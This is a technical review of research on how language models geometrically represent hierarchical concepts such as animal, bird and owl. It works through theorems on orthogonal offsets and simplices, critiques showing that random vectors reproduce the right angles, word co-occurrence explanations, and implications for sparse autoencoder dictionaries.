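The definition fixes a concept's direction but not its length, because doubling a representation gives another valid one. An offset such as "bird minus animal" has no meaning without lengths, which Theorem 4 of the paper supplies.

Choe and colleagues illustrate the theorem in their conference slides with the tokens "flower", "car", "tiger" and "dog". The contrast tiger-to-dog is subordinate to "animal", so adding the animal vector can't change the odds between those two tokens. The formula for the log odds then implies that the vector has the same dot product with both. The same is true of any two animal tokens, or any two non-animals, such as "flower" and "car". The dot product must be higher for animals, because adding the vector makes them more likely. Adding a constant vector to every token doesn't affect the softmax, so we can move the origin to make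 the dot product zero for non-animals.

If $\mathbf{u}$ is the animal direction with length 1, then

$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{g}(y) = \begin{cases} b & \text{if } y \text{ is an animal token} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

with the same $b > 0$ for every animal. Choe and colleagues take $b$ as the length of the concept, which makes its vector representation $\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}} = b\,\mathbf{u}$. Geometrically, all animal tokens lie on one flat sheet perpendicular to $\mathbf{u}$, and the concept vector runs from the origin to the nearest point of the sheet.

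An animal token's dot product with the full vector, which I'll call its reading, is $b^2$. If "animal" has length 3 and "bird" has length 5, every animal token has an animal reading of 9, and every bird token also has a bird reading of 25.

In the exact theory, typical and untypical members of a category have the same reading, so an ostrich has the same bird reading as a robin. Choe and colleagues predict that readings in real models will scatter around the two values, with a spread that is small compared with the gap between them.

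### Polytopes and simplices

Once concepts have lengths, we can add and subtract them. The contrast mammal-to-bird is $\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{bird}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{mammal}}$, whose reading is positive on bird tokens, negative on mammal tokens and zero on all others.

A category with several values, such as {mammal, bird, reptile, fish}, is represented as a polytope, the convex hull of the vectors for its values. The hull contains every weighted average of those vectors with non-negative weights that sum to 1. For these four values it is a tetrahedron, unless the four points lie in a plane.

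Choe and colleagues prove that mutually exclusive attributes form a simplex if the model can give them any combination of probabilities. A simplex with $k$ corners extends in $k - 1$ dimensions, so three attributes form a triangle and four form a tetrahedron. In a triangle with corners "bird", "mammal" and "fish", moving towards the fish corner at a right angle to the opposite side makes fish more likely without changing the odds of bird against mammal. If the three attributes lay on a line, no movement along it could do this.

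The condition can fail when word arithmetic holds exactly. If "king" minus "queen" equals "roi" minus "reine", the four token vectors are the corners of a parallelogram. The odds of "king" against "queen" then always equal those of "roi" against "reine", so the model can't make both "king" and "reine" more likely than "queen" and "roi".

The definition of a polytope allows categories whose members are unrelated in meaning, such as the paper's example {dog, sandwich, running}. The simplex condition is meant to pick out natural categories, but *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* reports that random lists of words also form simplices.

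### Four right angles

Theorem 8 has four parts, and all of them assume that exact vector representations exist:

| Part | What is perpendicular | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | A parent and the offset of its child | animal ⊥ (bird − animal) |
| (b) | A parent and the difference between two children | animal ⊥ (bird − mammal) |
| (c) | A contrast and the difference between two children of one side | (animal − plant) ⊥ (bird − mammal) |
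| (d) | Successive offsets down a chain | (bird − animal) ⊥ (owl − bird) |

The proof of part (a) runs as follows, with the numbers from the example:

1. Take the offset $\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{bird}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}$ and compute its reading on every token. Birds get $25 - 9 = 16$, other animals get $0 - 9 = -9$, and everything else gets 0.
2. Adding the offset to a context therefore raises birds against other animals. It doesn't change the odds between two birds, between two other animals or between two non-animals. So the offset is a linear representation of the contrast from "other animal" to "bird".
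3. Both sides of that contrast are animals, which makes it subordinate to "animal". By definition, adding $\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}$ can't change its odds.
4. In the merged space, a nonzero dot product between $\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}$ and the offset would mean that adding one does change the other. The dot product must be zero.

Part (b) follows by subtraction, because "animal" has the same dot product with "bird" as with "mammal". In part (c), "plant" is also perpendicular to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", because adding "plant" doesn't change the odds between birds and mammals.

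Part (d) uses Pythagoras. By part (a), the squared length of an offset is the difference between the squared lengths of its two concepts. If "owl" has length 13, the squared lengths of the offsets are $25 - 9 = 16$ from animal to bird, $169 - 25 = 144$ from bird to owl, and $169 - 9 = 160$ from animal to owl. Since $16 + 144 = 160$, the first two offsets meet at a right angle.

Step 4 is the least secure part of the proof. Step 3 uses the dot products of "animal" with *token* vectors, but the conclusion is about its dot product with another *concept* vector. Merging the two spaces connects these, but Park and colleagues proved the merging for concepts that pairs of words can express, such as male-to-female. "Other animal" has no natural word-by-word pairing with "bird".

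### A check using correlations

We can check the result without step 4. Whitening gives the token vectors a variance of 1 in every direction and no correlation between directions. For any two vectors $\mathbf{u}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, it follows that

$$\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v} = \text{Cov}_y\big(\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{g}(y),\ \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{g}(y)\big),$$

where the covariance is over all tokens in the vocabulary. The cosine similarity of two concept vectors is therefore the correlation between their readings.

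Let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the shares of the vocabulary that are animals and birds, both small, and let $L_a$ and $L_b$ be the lengths of the two concepts. The animal reading is $L_a^2$ on a share $p_a$ of tokens and zero elsewhere, so its variance is about $L_a^4\,p_a$. This must equal $L_a^2$, which gives $L_a^2 \approx 1/p_a$, and likewise $L_b^2 \approx 1/p_b$. The two readings are both nonzero only on birds, so

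$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{bird}} \approx L_a^2\,L_b^2\,p_b \approx L_a^2.$$

The dot product of "animal" with "bird" equals that of "animal" with itself, up to a small error that shrinks with $p_a$, so "animal" is nearly perpendicular to the difference between the two vectors. This supports part (a). But the only fact about birds that the calculation uses is that their tokens are a subset of the animal tokens, so it is unclear how much we can learn about a trained model from the right angle.

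### The cosines in the 3-4-5 example

The dot product of "animal" and "bird" is 9, which gives the cosine similarity of $9/(3 \times 5) = 3/5$ used earlier.

For "bird" and "mammal", the shared animal part again contributes 9, but the two offsets may contribute something as well:

$$\frac{9 + \mathbf{b}_{\text{bird}}\cdot\mathbf{b}_{\text{mammal}}}{25}.$$

If the siblings' offsets are perpendicular to each other, the cosine is $9/25 = 0.36$. Theorem 8 shows that each offset is perpendicular to the parent, but it doesn't specify the angle between siblings' offsets.

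*Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) also puts each offset at a right angle to its parent, but arranges the offsets as a simplex. If that simplex is regular and centred on the parent, three offsets point 120 degrees apart and each pair has a dot product of $-8$, so the cosine between siblings is only 0.04.

Exact readings and whitening together determine the angles. No token is both a bird and a mammal, so the two readings are never nonzero at once, and their correlation is slightly negative but close to zero. Siblings should then be almost perpendicular. The cosine between parent and child is $\sqrt{p_b/p_a}$, so a cosine of 3/5 would mean that 36% of animal tokens are birds. Three such kinds would add up to 108% of animal tokens, so the 3-4-5 family fits the exact theory only roughly.

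Choe and colleagues argue instead that the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" should have a substantial cosine similarity because both contain "animal". They find similar vectors for siblings when they estimate concepts from WordNet. By the correlation formula, this similarity must come from inexact readings, for instance if mammal words score somewhat above zero on the estimated bird vector. The figure of 9/25 is therefore best treated as an illustration of an imperfect, more realistic model, not a prediction of the theorem.

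### Trees in flat and curved space

The vectors for "animal", "bird" and "owl" get longer at each step, from 3 to 5 to 13 in the example, because each level adds a perpendicular component. General concepts therefore lie closer to the origin than specific ones.

*Is the Geometry Doing the Work?* (2026) notes that hyperbolic embeddings, an older way to represent hierarchies, typically have the same layout but in a curved space. *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations* (2017) describes hyperbolic space as a continuous version of a tree. The volume of the space grows exponentially with distance from the centre, much as the number of branches in a tree grows with depth. According to *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings* (2018), two hyperbolic dimensions are enough to embed any tree with arbitrarily low distortion, whereas no number of flat dimensions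 is enough.

Perpendicular offsets use many more dimensions. A tree that forks in two at each of eleven levels has 2,047 forks, and if each fork needs its own direction, they would use all but one of Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Language models have more than enough dimensions for smaller trees, though, and *Minimax Rates for Hyperbolic Hierarchical Learning* (2026) places the practical advantage of hyperbolic space mainly in low dimensions.

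Flat space also distorts distances in a hierarchy. When all offsets are perpendicular, the *squared* distances add up along the branches, so two concepts separated by four equal steps are only twice as far apart as neighbours. Choe and colleagues found no connection to hyperbolic geometry in language models. *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) measured how closely distances between hidden states resemble distances in a tree, and found that the final layers were usually more tree-like than the middle ones. This doesn't show that a model's space is curved, but it suggests that results about the last layer may not carry over to earlier ones.

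### Exact vectors are rare

Every part of the theory assumes that exact representations exist. For Gemma-2B, Theorem 4 requires an "animal" vector to give one value on all animal tokens and another on all the rest. The vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, so the vector's 2,048 numbers must satisfy about 256,000 conditions, which is possible only if the tokens are arranged very conveniently.

An exact vector can't exist for every concept. Suppose each token had one, with a positive reading on that token and zero on all others. The token vectors would then be linearly independent, and a 2,048-dimensional space can hold at most 2,048 linearly independent vectors. The model therefore has to approximate, and the theory doesn't bound how far the angles move when the readings are slightly off.

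There are reasons to expect decent approximations for common concepts. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) studies a simplified model in which hidden yes-or-no concepts determine both the context and the next token. It proves that next-token prediction, combined with the tendencies of gradient descent, pushes each concept towards a single direction. However, its main results assume that every combination of concepts corresponds to some token. A hierarchical family breaks that assumption, because no token represents a bird without also representing an animal.

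*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* instead attributes approximate right angles to how often related words appear near each other.

### Concepts as lists of tokens

The theory also requires a concept to be a list of single tokens, each of which either has the attribute or lacks it. "Crane" is a problem because it can mean a bird or a machine. If it is on the list of birds, it must have the full bird reading even in a sentence about a building site. Names that take several tokens can't be on any list, and neither can properties of a whole answer, such as truthfulness, as *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* points out. The same critique observes that a pair of tokens doesn't identify a concept. "King" and "queen" differ in gender, but also in first letter and in rank as playing cards.

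Xiong (2026), in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models*, objects that a list of members leaves out what the members have in common. Xiong instead defines "bird" by attributes such as having feathers and laying eggs. Each attribute has a direction and a threshold, and a concept is the region in which all of its attributes exceed their thresholds. "Owl" has all the attributes of "bird" plus others, so its region is smaller and lies inside the bird region. Members of a concept can still differ, since a robin can exceed the thresholds by more than an ostrich does. But someone has to choose the attributes, and Xiong's experiments used GPT-4o to do so.

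Lists of tokens do have one practical advantage. They make the theory easy to test, because WordNet already supplies hundreds of them.

### Only the last layer

For SAEs, the most serious restriction is that the results apply only to the final layer, because the proofs use the softmax and the whitening uses the unembedding vectors. Activations in the middle layers go through many more nonlinear steps before they affect a token's score, and there is no vocabulary of vectors there from which to estimate the inner product. Most of the SAEs in the experiments on splitting and absorption read from internal layers, whose geometry Choe and colleagues call an important open question.

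In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for hierarchies in activations, including those for names that span several tokens. They estimated a linear map from a child's activation in an earlier layer to its parent's in a later one, for example from "Tokyo" to "Japan", and inverted it to get a direction for each parent. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the correct parent 75% of the time on held-out branches of the hierarchy. Subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new one made the model's output favor the new parent in 56% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random directions of the same size.

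One of their experiments resembles part (b) of Theorem 8, under which moving between siblings shouldn't affect their parent. They edited a city's country to another in the same region, such as from Japan to China, and checked whether the model still placed the city in Eastern Asia. It kept the correct region in 85% of cases. (Their location hierarchy uses "part of" instead of "kind of", so it isn't a feature family in the strict sense.)

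This is weaker support than it seems, because the edit changed the country in only 42% of cases, and an edit with no effect would also preserve the region. A cruder method, which averaged the activations of each parent's children, preserved the region slightly more often and changed the country less often. The study shows that directions for parents in the middle layers influence the model's answers. It didn't test whether those directions are perpendicular to the children's offsets, which would require an inner product suited to those layers.

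## Is the geometry learned or automatic

The theory predicts that "animal" is at a right angle to "bird minus animal". Choe and colleagues checked this on the token vectors of Gemma-2B and found cosines close to zero. But two random directions in a 2,048-dimensional space are also nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2048}$, or 0.02. The measurement is therefore informative about the model only if meaningless vectors would have given a different result.

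### A vector for every group of words

To get a large set of concepts, Choe and colleagues took each meaning in WordNet and collected all the words at or below it in the kind-of hierarchy. They added plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms, then kept the groups with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. This left 593 noun groups and 364 verb groups.

Since exact concept vectors rarely exist, they used a variant of linear discriminant analysis, which looks for a direction along which the group's words have a large average projection and a small spread. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_w$ be the mean of the whitened vectors in group $w$ and $\Sigma_w$ their covariance. The estimate is

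$$\mathbf{u}_w = \frac{\Sigma_w^{\dagger}\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_w}{\|\Sigma_w^{\dagger}\,\boldsymbol{\mu}_w\|}, \qquad \boldsymbol{\ell}_w = (\mathbf{u}_w\cdot\boldsymbol{\mu}_w)\,\mathbf{u}_w,$$

where $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the inverse when a matrix doesn't have one. The first formula favours directions in which the words agree with each other. The second sets the vector's length to the words' average projection, as Theorem 4 requires.

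If the words spread equally in all directions, $\boldsymbol{\ell}_w$ is their mean. Choe and colleagues note that the two are similar in practice, although projections onto the mean vary more. The calculations below use the mean because it is easier to reason about.

### Words the estimate hasn't seen

When a space has more dimensions than a list has words, a direction that fits the list is easy to find. Choe and colleagues therefore estimated each vector from 70% of the group's words and tested it on the other 30%. They divided each reading by the vector's squared length, so group members should score 1 and other words 0. For most noun groups, the held-out words scored close to 1 and random words close to 0.

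As a control, they shuffled the vectors among the tokens, so that "dog" might receive the vector for "seven". The held-out scores then fell to about 0. A direction fitted to some words from an arbitrary list doesn't identify the others, so the original result depends on what Gemma learned about words. The verb groups gave similar results, and so did the nouns in LLaMA-3-8B, a larger model from Meta.

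This is the strongest evidence in the paper, but the way the words were split into training and test sets may weaken it. Because the groups include plurals and capitalised forms, "dog" could be among the training words and "Dogs" among the test words. The two probably have similar vectors whether or not the model has a general "mammal" direction. Shuffling doesn't control for this, since it also separates "dog" from "Dogs". Keeping all forms of a word on the same side of the split would make the test fairer.

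### Moving the odds

The definition of a concept vector also requires that adding it changes the target concept and leaves finer distinctions alone. Choe and colleagues tested three pairs of contrasts. In each case they added a vector for the broad contrast, scaled to a standard length, and measured how the log odds changed between pairs of tokens:

| Contrast added | Change in its own log odds | Finer contrast | Change in its log odds |
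|---|---|---|---|
| Plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | Mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| Fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | Crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| Scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | Athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The figures are means and standard deviations over all token pairs. A change of 5.13 multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170.

By the formula for log odds, the change depends only on the added vector and the two token vectors, so calculating it didn't require any text. The table is therefore another measurement of projections rather than an experiment on the model's behaviour. Unlike the held-out test, it uses vectors estimated from all the words in each group.

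A rough calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows how large a gap fitting alone could produce. A whitened token vector has a squared length of about $d = 2048$, and the mean of a list of $N$ unrelated tokens has a squared length of about $d/N$. Two such lists are therefore about $\sqrt{2d/N}$ apart along the normalised difference between their means. For lists of 100 tokens, the gap is 6.4, which is larger than the gap for plants and animals. For lists of 50, the smallest allowed, it is about 9. Fitting is therefore unlikely to explain the third row, but the first row is hard to interpret without knowing how many words each group contained.

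The small changes in the finer contrasts are also weaker evidence than they look. Adding any vector of length 1 changes the log odds between two random tokens by an amount with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The spread of 1.22 for mammals and reptiles isn't much smaller. With that spread, the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile commonly rise or fall by a factor of about 3, whereas under the exact theory they would not change for any pair.

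### Bleggs and rubes

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues raise the main objection in *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*. They argue that the right-angle and polytope results are "trivially true in high-dimensional spaces", and that whitening makes them even easier to obtain.

Golechha and colleagues illustrate this with a vocabulary of six tokens, $a$ to $f$, in six dimensions, which is enough for whitening to make all six vectors perpendicular, each with length 1. They then invent a hierarchy in which $a$, $b$ and $c$ are "bleggs" and $d$, $e$ and $f$ are "rubes". Among the bleggs, $a$ is a "lant", $b$ is a "nant" and $c$ is a "blip". These categories have nothing to do with how anyone uses the tokens, yet according to Golechha and colleagues they satisfy the first three parts of Theorem 8.

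Their arithmetic for part (a) has a mistake. They write the blegg vector as the sum $\mathbf{a} + \mathbf{b} + \mathbf{c}$, which gives

$$(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})\cdot\big(\mathbf{a} - (\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})\big) = 1 - 3 = -2$$

instead of 0. But the sum doesn't have the length that Choe and colleagues' definition requires. The unit vector in the blegg direction is $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})/\sqrt{3}$. Its dot product with each blegg is $1/\sqrt{3}$, and this must also be the length of the concept vector. The correct blegg vector is therefore the mean, $(\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c})/3$, and

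$$\frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}}{3}\cdot\left(\mathbf{a} - \frac{\mathbf{a}+\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{c}}{3}\right) = \frac13 - \frac13 = 0.$$

So the objection survives the correction. With the right length, an invented hierarchy satisfies part (a) exactly. Parts (b) and (c) hold with either length. (Whitening also centres the vectors, which leaves only five dimensions for six tokens, so they can't be exactly perpendicular. The right angles still hold, because every pair of tokens has the same dot product.)

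Gemma has 125 tokens for each dimension, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and Golechha and colleagues expect invented hierarchies to satisfy the theorem up to an error of about $1/\sqrt{2048}$.

Choe and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in an appendix. They imagine a nonsense parent group {dog, sandwich, running, France, scientist, diamond} with the child group {dog, sandwich, running}, and give every token a random vector. If the parent group has $N$ tokens, the squared length of its mean is about $d/N$. The dot product of the child's mean with the parent's mean is also about $d/N$, because the child's tokens are all in the parent group. The difference between the two means is therefore approximately perpendicular to the parent's mean.

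### Nonsense, untrained vectors, and joy

Golechha and colleagues also ran Choe and colleagues' code on five lists of unrelated objects, which shouldn't have any special geometry. The lists, one of which begins with "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", first appeared in a shorter post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*. They produced the same right angles and simplices as the animal categories. The animal categories also produced these right angles and simplices when Golechha and colleagues replaced Gemma's token vectors with random, untrained ones.

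These results show that the original plots of animal words can't distinguish a trained model from noise. Choe and colleagues estimated the vectors for those plots from the same words they plotted, so a good fit was almost guaranteed. The held-out test doesn't have this problem.

Another experiment used lists of emotion words and found that "joy" and "sadness" were nearly perpendicular. Golechha and colleagues argue that opposites should point in opposite directions. This argument is less convincing, because the theory treats joy and sadness as siblings under "emotion". The opposite of "joy" is "not joy", which includes "table" as well as "grief". Exact readings make siblings nearly perpendicular, and moving a model from sadness to joy would mean adding the difference between the two vectors. The perpendicular result is therefore consistent with the theory but doesn't support it, since random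 lists produce the same result.

Jiang and colleagues found in simulations of their simplified model that training also tends to produce nearly perpendicular representations when there are enough dimensions, even for concepts that depend on each other.

### What happens when parent and child share fewer words

Choe and colleagues ran two versions of their shuffled control, and only one addresses much of this objection. In the other, they estimated every vector from all of its group's words, and the cosine between the parent and the offset was near zero for both the real and the shuffled vectors. They predict this result in their appendix for any pair of lists where one contains the other.

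They then drew a separate 70% sample for each group, so the parent's sample no longer included all of the child's words. The cosine stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

The paper doesn't derive this value, but we can calculate it for random vectors. Let $q$ be the share of words sampled and $r$ the child's share of the parent's words. The dot product between the child's and parent's means is still about $d/N$. The parent's squared length rises to $d/(qN)$, because random vectors cancel out less when there are fewer of them. The child's vector therefore has too little of the parent in it, and the cosine is

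$$-\frac{1/q - 1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{q}\left(\dfrac{1}{qr} + \dfrac{1}{q} - 2\right)}}.$$

With $q = 0.7$, this is −0.24 if the child has half of the parent's words and −0.16 if it has a quarter. Sampling alone would therefore produce a value of about −0.2 if the words in a group had nothing in common.

Real animal words have something in common, so any 70% of them give roughly the same mean, and the right angle remains. This answers the objection that the claim about parents and offsets follows automatically from overlapping lists.

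However, the result adds less to the held-out test than it might seem to. If the "bird" vector is the mean of the bird words, then

$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\cdot(\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{bird}} - \boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}) = \big(\text{average animal reading of a bird word}\big) - \|\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\|^2.$$

This is zero exactly when bird words average 1 on the scale of the held-out test, so the right angle means that birds are about as "animal" as animals in general. The reservation about word forms applies here too, since having "dog" in one sample and "dogs" in the other would partly make up for the missing overlap.

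### A random parent

In another control, Choe and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept. The cosine was then far from zero, which they took as evidence that the right angle isn't just a by-product of high dimensions.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that this contrast is nearly trivial. Suppose the child's vector $\mathbf{c}$ is perpendicular to a random concept's vector $\mathbf{r}$, as unrelated vectors usually are. Then

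$$\cos(\mathbf{c} - \mathbf{r},\, \mathbf{r}) = \frac{-\|\mathbf{r}\|}{\sqrt{\|\mathbf{c}\|^2 + \|\mathbf{r}\|^2}},$$

which is −0.71 if the two vectors have the same length. Subtracting a vector from something unrelated to it always leaves a difference that points partly away from it. The control therefore shows only that a child's vector overlaps with its own parent's more than with a stranger's. Random token vectors would pass it as well, provided that the parent's list contained the child's.

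A check on whitening is similarly ambiguous. When Choe and colleagues centred Gemma's vectors without whitening them, the cosines moved away from zero. This result is consistent with their theory, which predicts right angles only for the causal inner product, but equally consistent with Golechha and colleagues' view that whitening helps to create the right angles.

### Siblings and polytopes

The similarity between siblings is easier to interpret. In Gemma, concepts that are close in WordNet have similar vectors, including siblings such as "bird" and "mammal". After shuffling, parents and children remain similar because their word lists overlap, but siblings do not. Siblings share few or no words, so overlap can't explain why their vectors are similar in the real model.

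This similarity is clearly learned, although it departs from the exact theory, in which siblings are almost perpendicular.

None of the controls supports the claim that categories form polytopes, because the convex hull of any finite set of points is a polytope. The stronger claim that natural categories form simplices would also hold for almost any vectors, including the shuffled ones, because three vectors are very unlikely to lie on a line, or four in a plane, in 2,048 dimensions.

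Golechha and colleagues make the same point about the inside of a polytope. A simplex with a few corners is flat in almost all of the 2,048 dimensions, so an unrelated vector has practically no chance of falling inside it. Finding "sandwich" outside the animal polytope is therefore no evidence that the polytope represents animals. A better test would be whether held-out words gather near the right corners, since shuffled vectors should fail it.

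### A tree made from word counts

So at least part of the geometry is learned, but the model may not have learned a hierarchy as such, and it may not use perpendicular directions to change one level of a concept without affecting the others. Nava and Wyart propose a simpler explanation in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, based on how often words appear near each other.

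Let $P_i$ be the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ the frequency with which words $i$ and $j$ occur close together. Nava and Wyart use the measure

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)},$$

which is 0 if two words appear together as often as chance would predict and approaches 2 if they appear together far more often. They assume that, apart from noise, $M_{ij}$ depends only on the number of steps between the two words in WordNet's hierarchy, and that it decreases with distance.

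They checked this assumption on English Wikipedia, where the average fell roughly exponentially:

$$M_{ij} \approx 1.967\,e^{-1.235\,\text{dist}(i,j)}.$$

According to this curve, words one step apart (such as "bird" and "animal") appear together about 1.8 times as often as expected by chance. The ratio falls to about 1.2 for words two steps apart and about 1.05 for words three steps apart.

Earlier research showed that word2vec, which gives each word a single fixed vector, learns vectors whose dot products approximately equal $M_{ij}$. If $M_{ij}$ depends only on distance in the tree, the geometry of the vectors follows from the shape of the tree.

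Nava and Wyart describe this geometry by its principal components, the directions that account for most of the variation among the vectors. For a regular binary tree, they prove that each component can either have a single value at each level of the tree or contrast the two branches below one fork and be zero everywhere else. This follows from the tree's symmetry, since swapping the two branches below a fork doesn't change any distances. They also prove that the largest component has the same sign for every word, and that the leading contrast for a higher fork is at least as large as that for a lower one. The components therefore split the tree from coarse to fine.

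Their example has "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. Putting the fitted curve into this tree gives the following sizes (eigenvalues) for the leading components:

| Component | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words, same sign | 3.5 |
| Animals against plants | 2.7 |
| Bird against fish | 1.8 |
| Flower against tree | 1.8 |

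The remaining three are smaller. A method that kept only two components would distinguish animals from plants but not birds from fish.

### Almost a right angle

This account doesn't assume any right angle between a parent and an offset, but it comes close to producing one. In the seven-word tree, take the mean of "animal", "bird" and "fish" as the animal vector and the word "bird" as the bird vector. The fitted curve gives

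$$\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\cdot\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{bird}} \approx 0.90, \qquad \|\boldsymbol{\ell}_{\text{animal}}\|^2 \approx 0.95,$$

and a cosine of −0.04 between "animal" and "bird minus animal", which is an angle of about 92.5 degrees. If we use "plant" as the parent instead, the cosine is −0.56. The small deviation from a right angle arises because the word "animal" is close to both of the others and so pulls the mean towards itself.

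This toy calculation lets the lists overlap, so on its own it can't separate the effect of word counts from the automatic effect. Nava and Wyart ran a more demanding test, in which they constructed vectors for thousands of words from the fitted curve alone, without using a language model, and applied Choe and colleagues' estimator with separate 70% samples. The cosines between parents and offsets again clustered near zero, though with more variation than in Gemma.

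So word counts are enough to produce roughly the pattern that Choe and colleagues observed. If Gemma's vectors arise in a similar way, their angles would normally deviate slightly from right angles, even with unlimited, noiseless data.

### Word2vec and Gemma compared

Nava and Wyart tested the coarse-to-fine prediction on 11,735 nouns that had an unambiguous place in WordNet and were single tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. For word2vec, they calculated 2,048-dimensional vectors directly from the Wikipedia counts. For Gemma 2B, they used the whitened token vectors.

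From WordNet they then sampled binary trees with three levels of forks, each containing 15 words, with up to 5,000 trees for each of 21 starting concepts. For each tree, they compared the top $k$ components predicted by the fitted curve with the top $k$ in the actual vectors:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\|U_k^{\top}V_k\|_F^2.$$

Here the columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the actual and predicted components, and $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if both sets span the same subspace and averages $k/15$ for a random subspace. Comparing whole subspaces matters because components of equal size, such as the bird–fish and flower–tree contrasts above, can come out as arbitrary mixtures of one another.

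Both word2vec and Gemma scored well above versions with shuffled words. They also scored higher than a stricter control, in which Nava and Wyart kept each tree's 15 vectors but shuffled their positions within the tree. The result therefore doesn't come just from choosing related words. With smaller trees of seven words, 144 starting concepts qualified, and most of them scored higher than the stricter control. Centred Gemma vectors without whitening also passed, so this pattern is less vulnerable to Golechha and colleagues' objection than the right angles are. In the middle layers of Gemma and a small Llama model, the match was much weaker but still better than chance.

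The theory strictly applies only to word2vec, and nobody has derived the same result for a transformer trained to predict the next token. Nava and Wyart show that word counts are sufficient for this geometry, but their conclusion that the organisation "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it" goes beyond that evidence. A model could learn the geometry from word counts and also benefit from being able to change "bird" to "fish" without disturbing "animal". The statistical and functional explanations predict nearly the same angles, so measuring the angles more precisely is unlikely to decide between them.

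### What word counts leave out

Distance in a tree is the same in both directions, so a model of co-occurrence based on distance contains no information about whether "animal" or "bird" is the more general concept. In the right-angle test, the researchers supply that information by putting bird words on the list for "animal" and not the other way round.

In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) found a similar limitation in mathematics, where definitions determine which concepts include others. For example, every ring is a group under addition, but not every group is a ring. Gangloff had a language model write texts about 97 mathematical structures, then ran the texts through four other models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Each structure's vector was its average activation minus the overall average.

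The vectors reflected how close two structures were in the hierarchy. However, at equal distance, a text about a structure scored no higher on a more general structure that included it than on an unrelated one. The more general structure scored higher in 49% to 55% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Simple word statistics did just as well. With Choe and colleagues' estimator, the right angle did not appear for these concepts, whose names often take several tokens. The setting differs from a vocabulary of single words, but the result suggests that the right angle may not extend far beyond such vocabularies.

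The models did contain the missing information. Gangloff trained a linear probe on statements that an object is or isn't an example of a structure, then tested it on structures left out of training. The difficult cases were near misses, such as a non-abelian group described as abelian. The probe ranked a true statement above a near miss about 85% of the time in the 7-billion-parameter model and 98% in the 32-billion one. The same probe trained on word counts did worse than chance.

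Models also seem to share more structure than word counts can explain. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, studied 23 models from six families. They placed about 300 words in short prompts, such as one asking about a word's conceptual category, and compared the models' tables of similarities between words. The models' tables matched one another much more closely than they matched those from word2vec or GloVe, another method based on word counts, and the gap grew in later layers. Hu and colleagues didn't test hierarchies, so their result is compatible with Nava and Wyart's explanation of the token vectors. But it makes that explanation less likely to fully account for the internal layers, where context has changed what each word's vector represents.

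## What the geometry implies for an SAE's latents

Whatever the source of the right angles, an SAE has to reconstruct bird, mammal and fish activations from a few latents. If the three vectors share an "animal" component, there are three obvious dictionaries for the family. We can compare them numerically using the 3-4-5 example, though this comparison is our own calculation, not a result from the literature.

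### Three dictionaries for one family

A corners-only dictionary has one latent per kind, pointing along the whole bird, mammal or fish vector. These vectors are the corners of the category's polytope. A parent-plus-offsets dictionary has one latent along the shared animal part and one along each offset. An absorbed mixture has corner latents for the common kinds and a parent latent for the rest. In the table, the mixture has corner latents for mammals and birds but not for fish.

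| Dictionary | Latents in total | Active on a bird | L1 on a bird | Squared error on a fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corners only | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Parent plus offsets | 4 | 2 | 3 + 4 = 7 | 0 |
| Absorbed mixture | 3 | 1 | 5 | 16 |

With only three kinds, the mixture is a poor use of three latents, since a latent for the fish corner would remove the error. The mixture makes sense when a family has more corners than the SAE can spare latents for, which is probably the normal case.

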